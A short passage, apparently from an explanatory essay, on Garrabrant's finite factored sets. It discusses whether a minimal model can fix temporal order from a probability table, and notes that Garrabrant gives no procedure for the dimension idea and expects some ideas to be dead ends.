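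Even with exact probabilities, someone would have to show that no other model with as few free probabilities produces the same table but a different temporal order. Garrabrant says only that the dimension could reveal some properties of the factored set. He gives no procedure for finding them, and he warns that some of the ideas in this part of his paper will very likely be dead ends.
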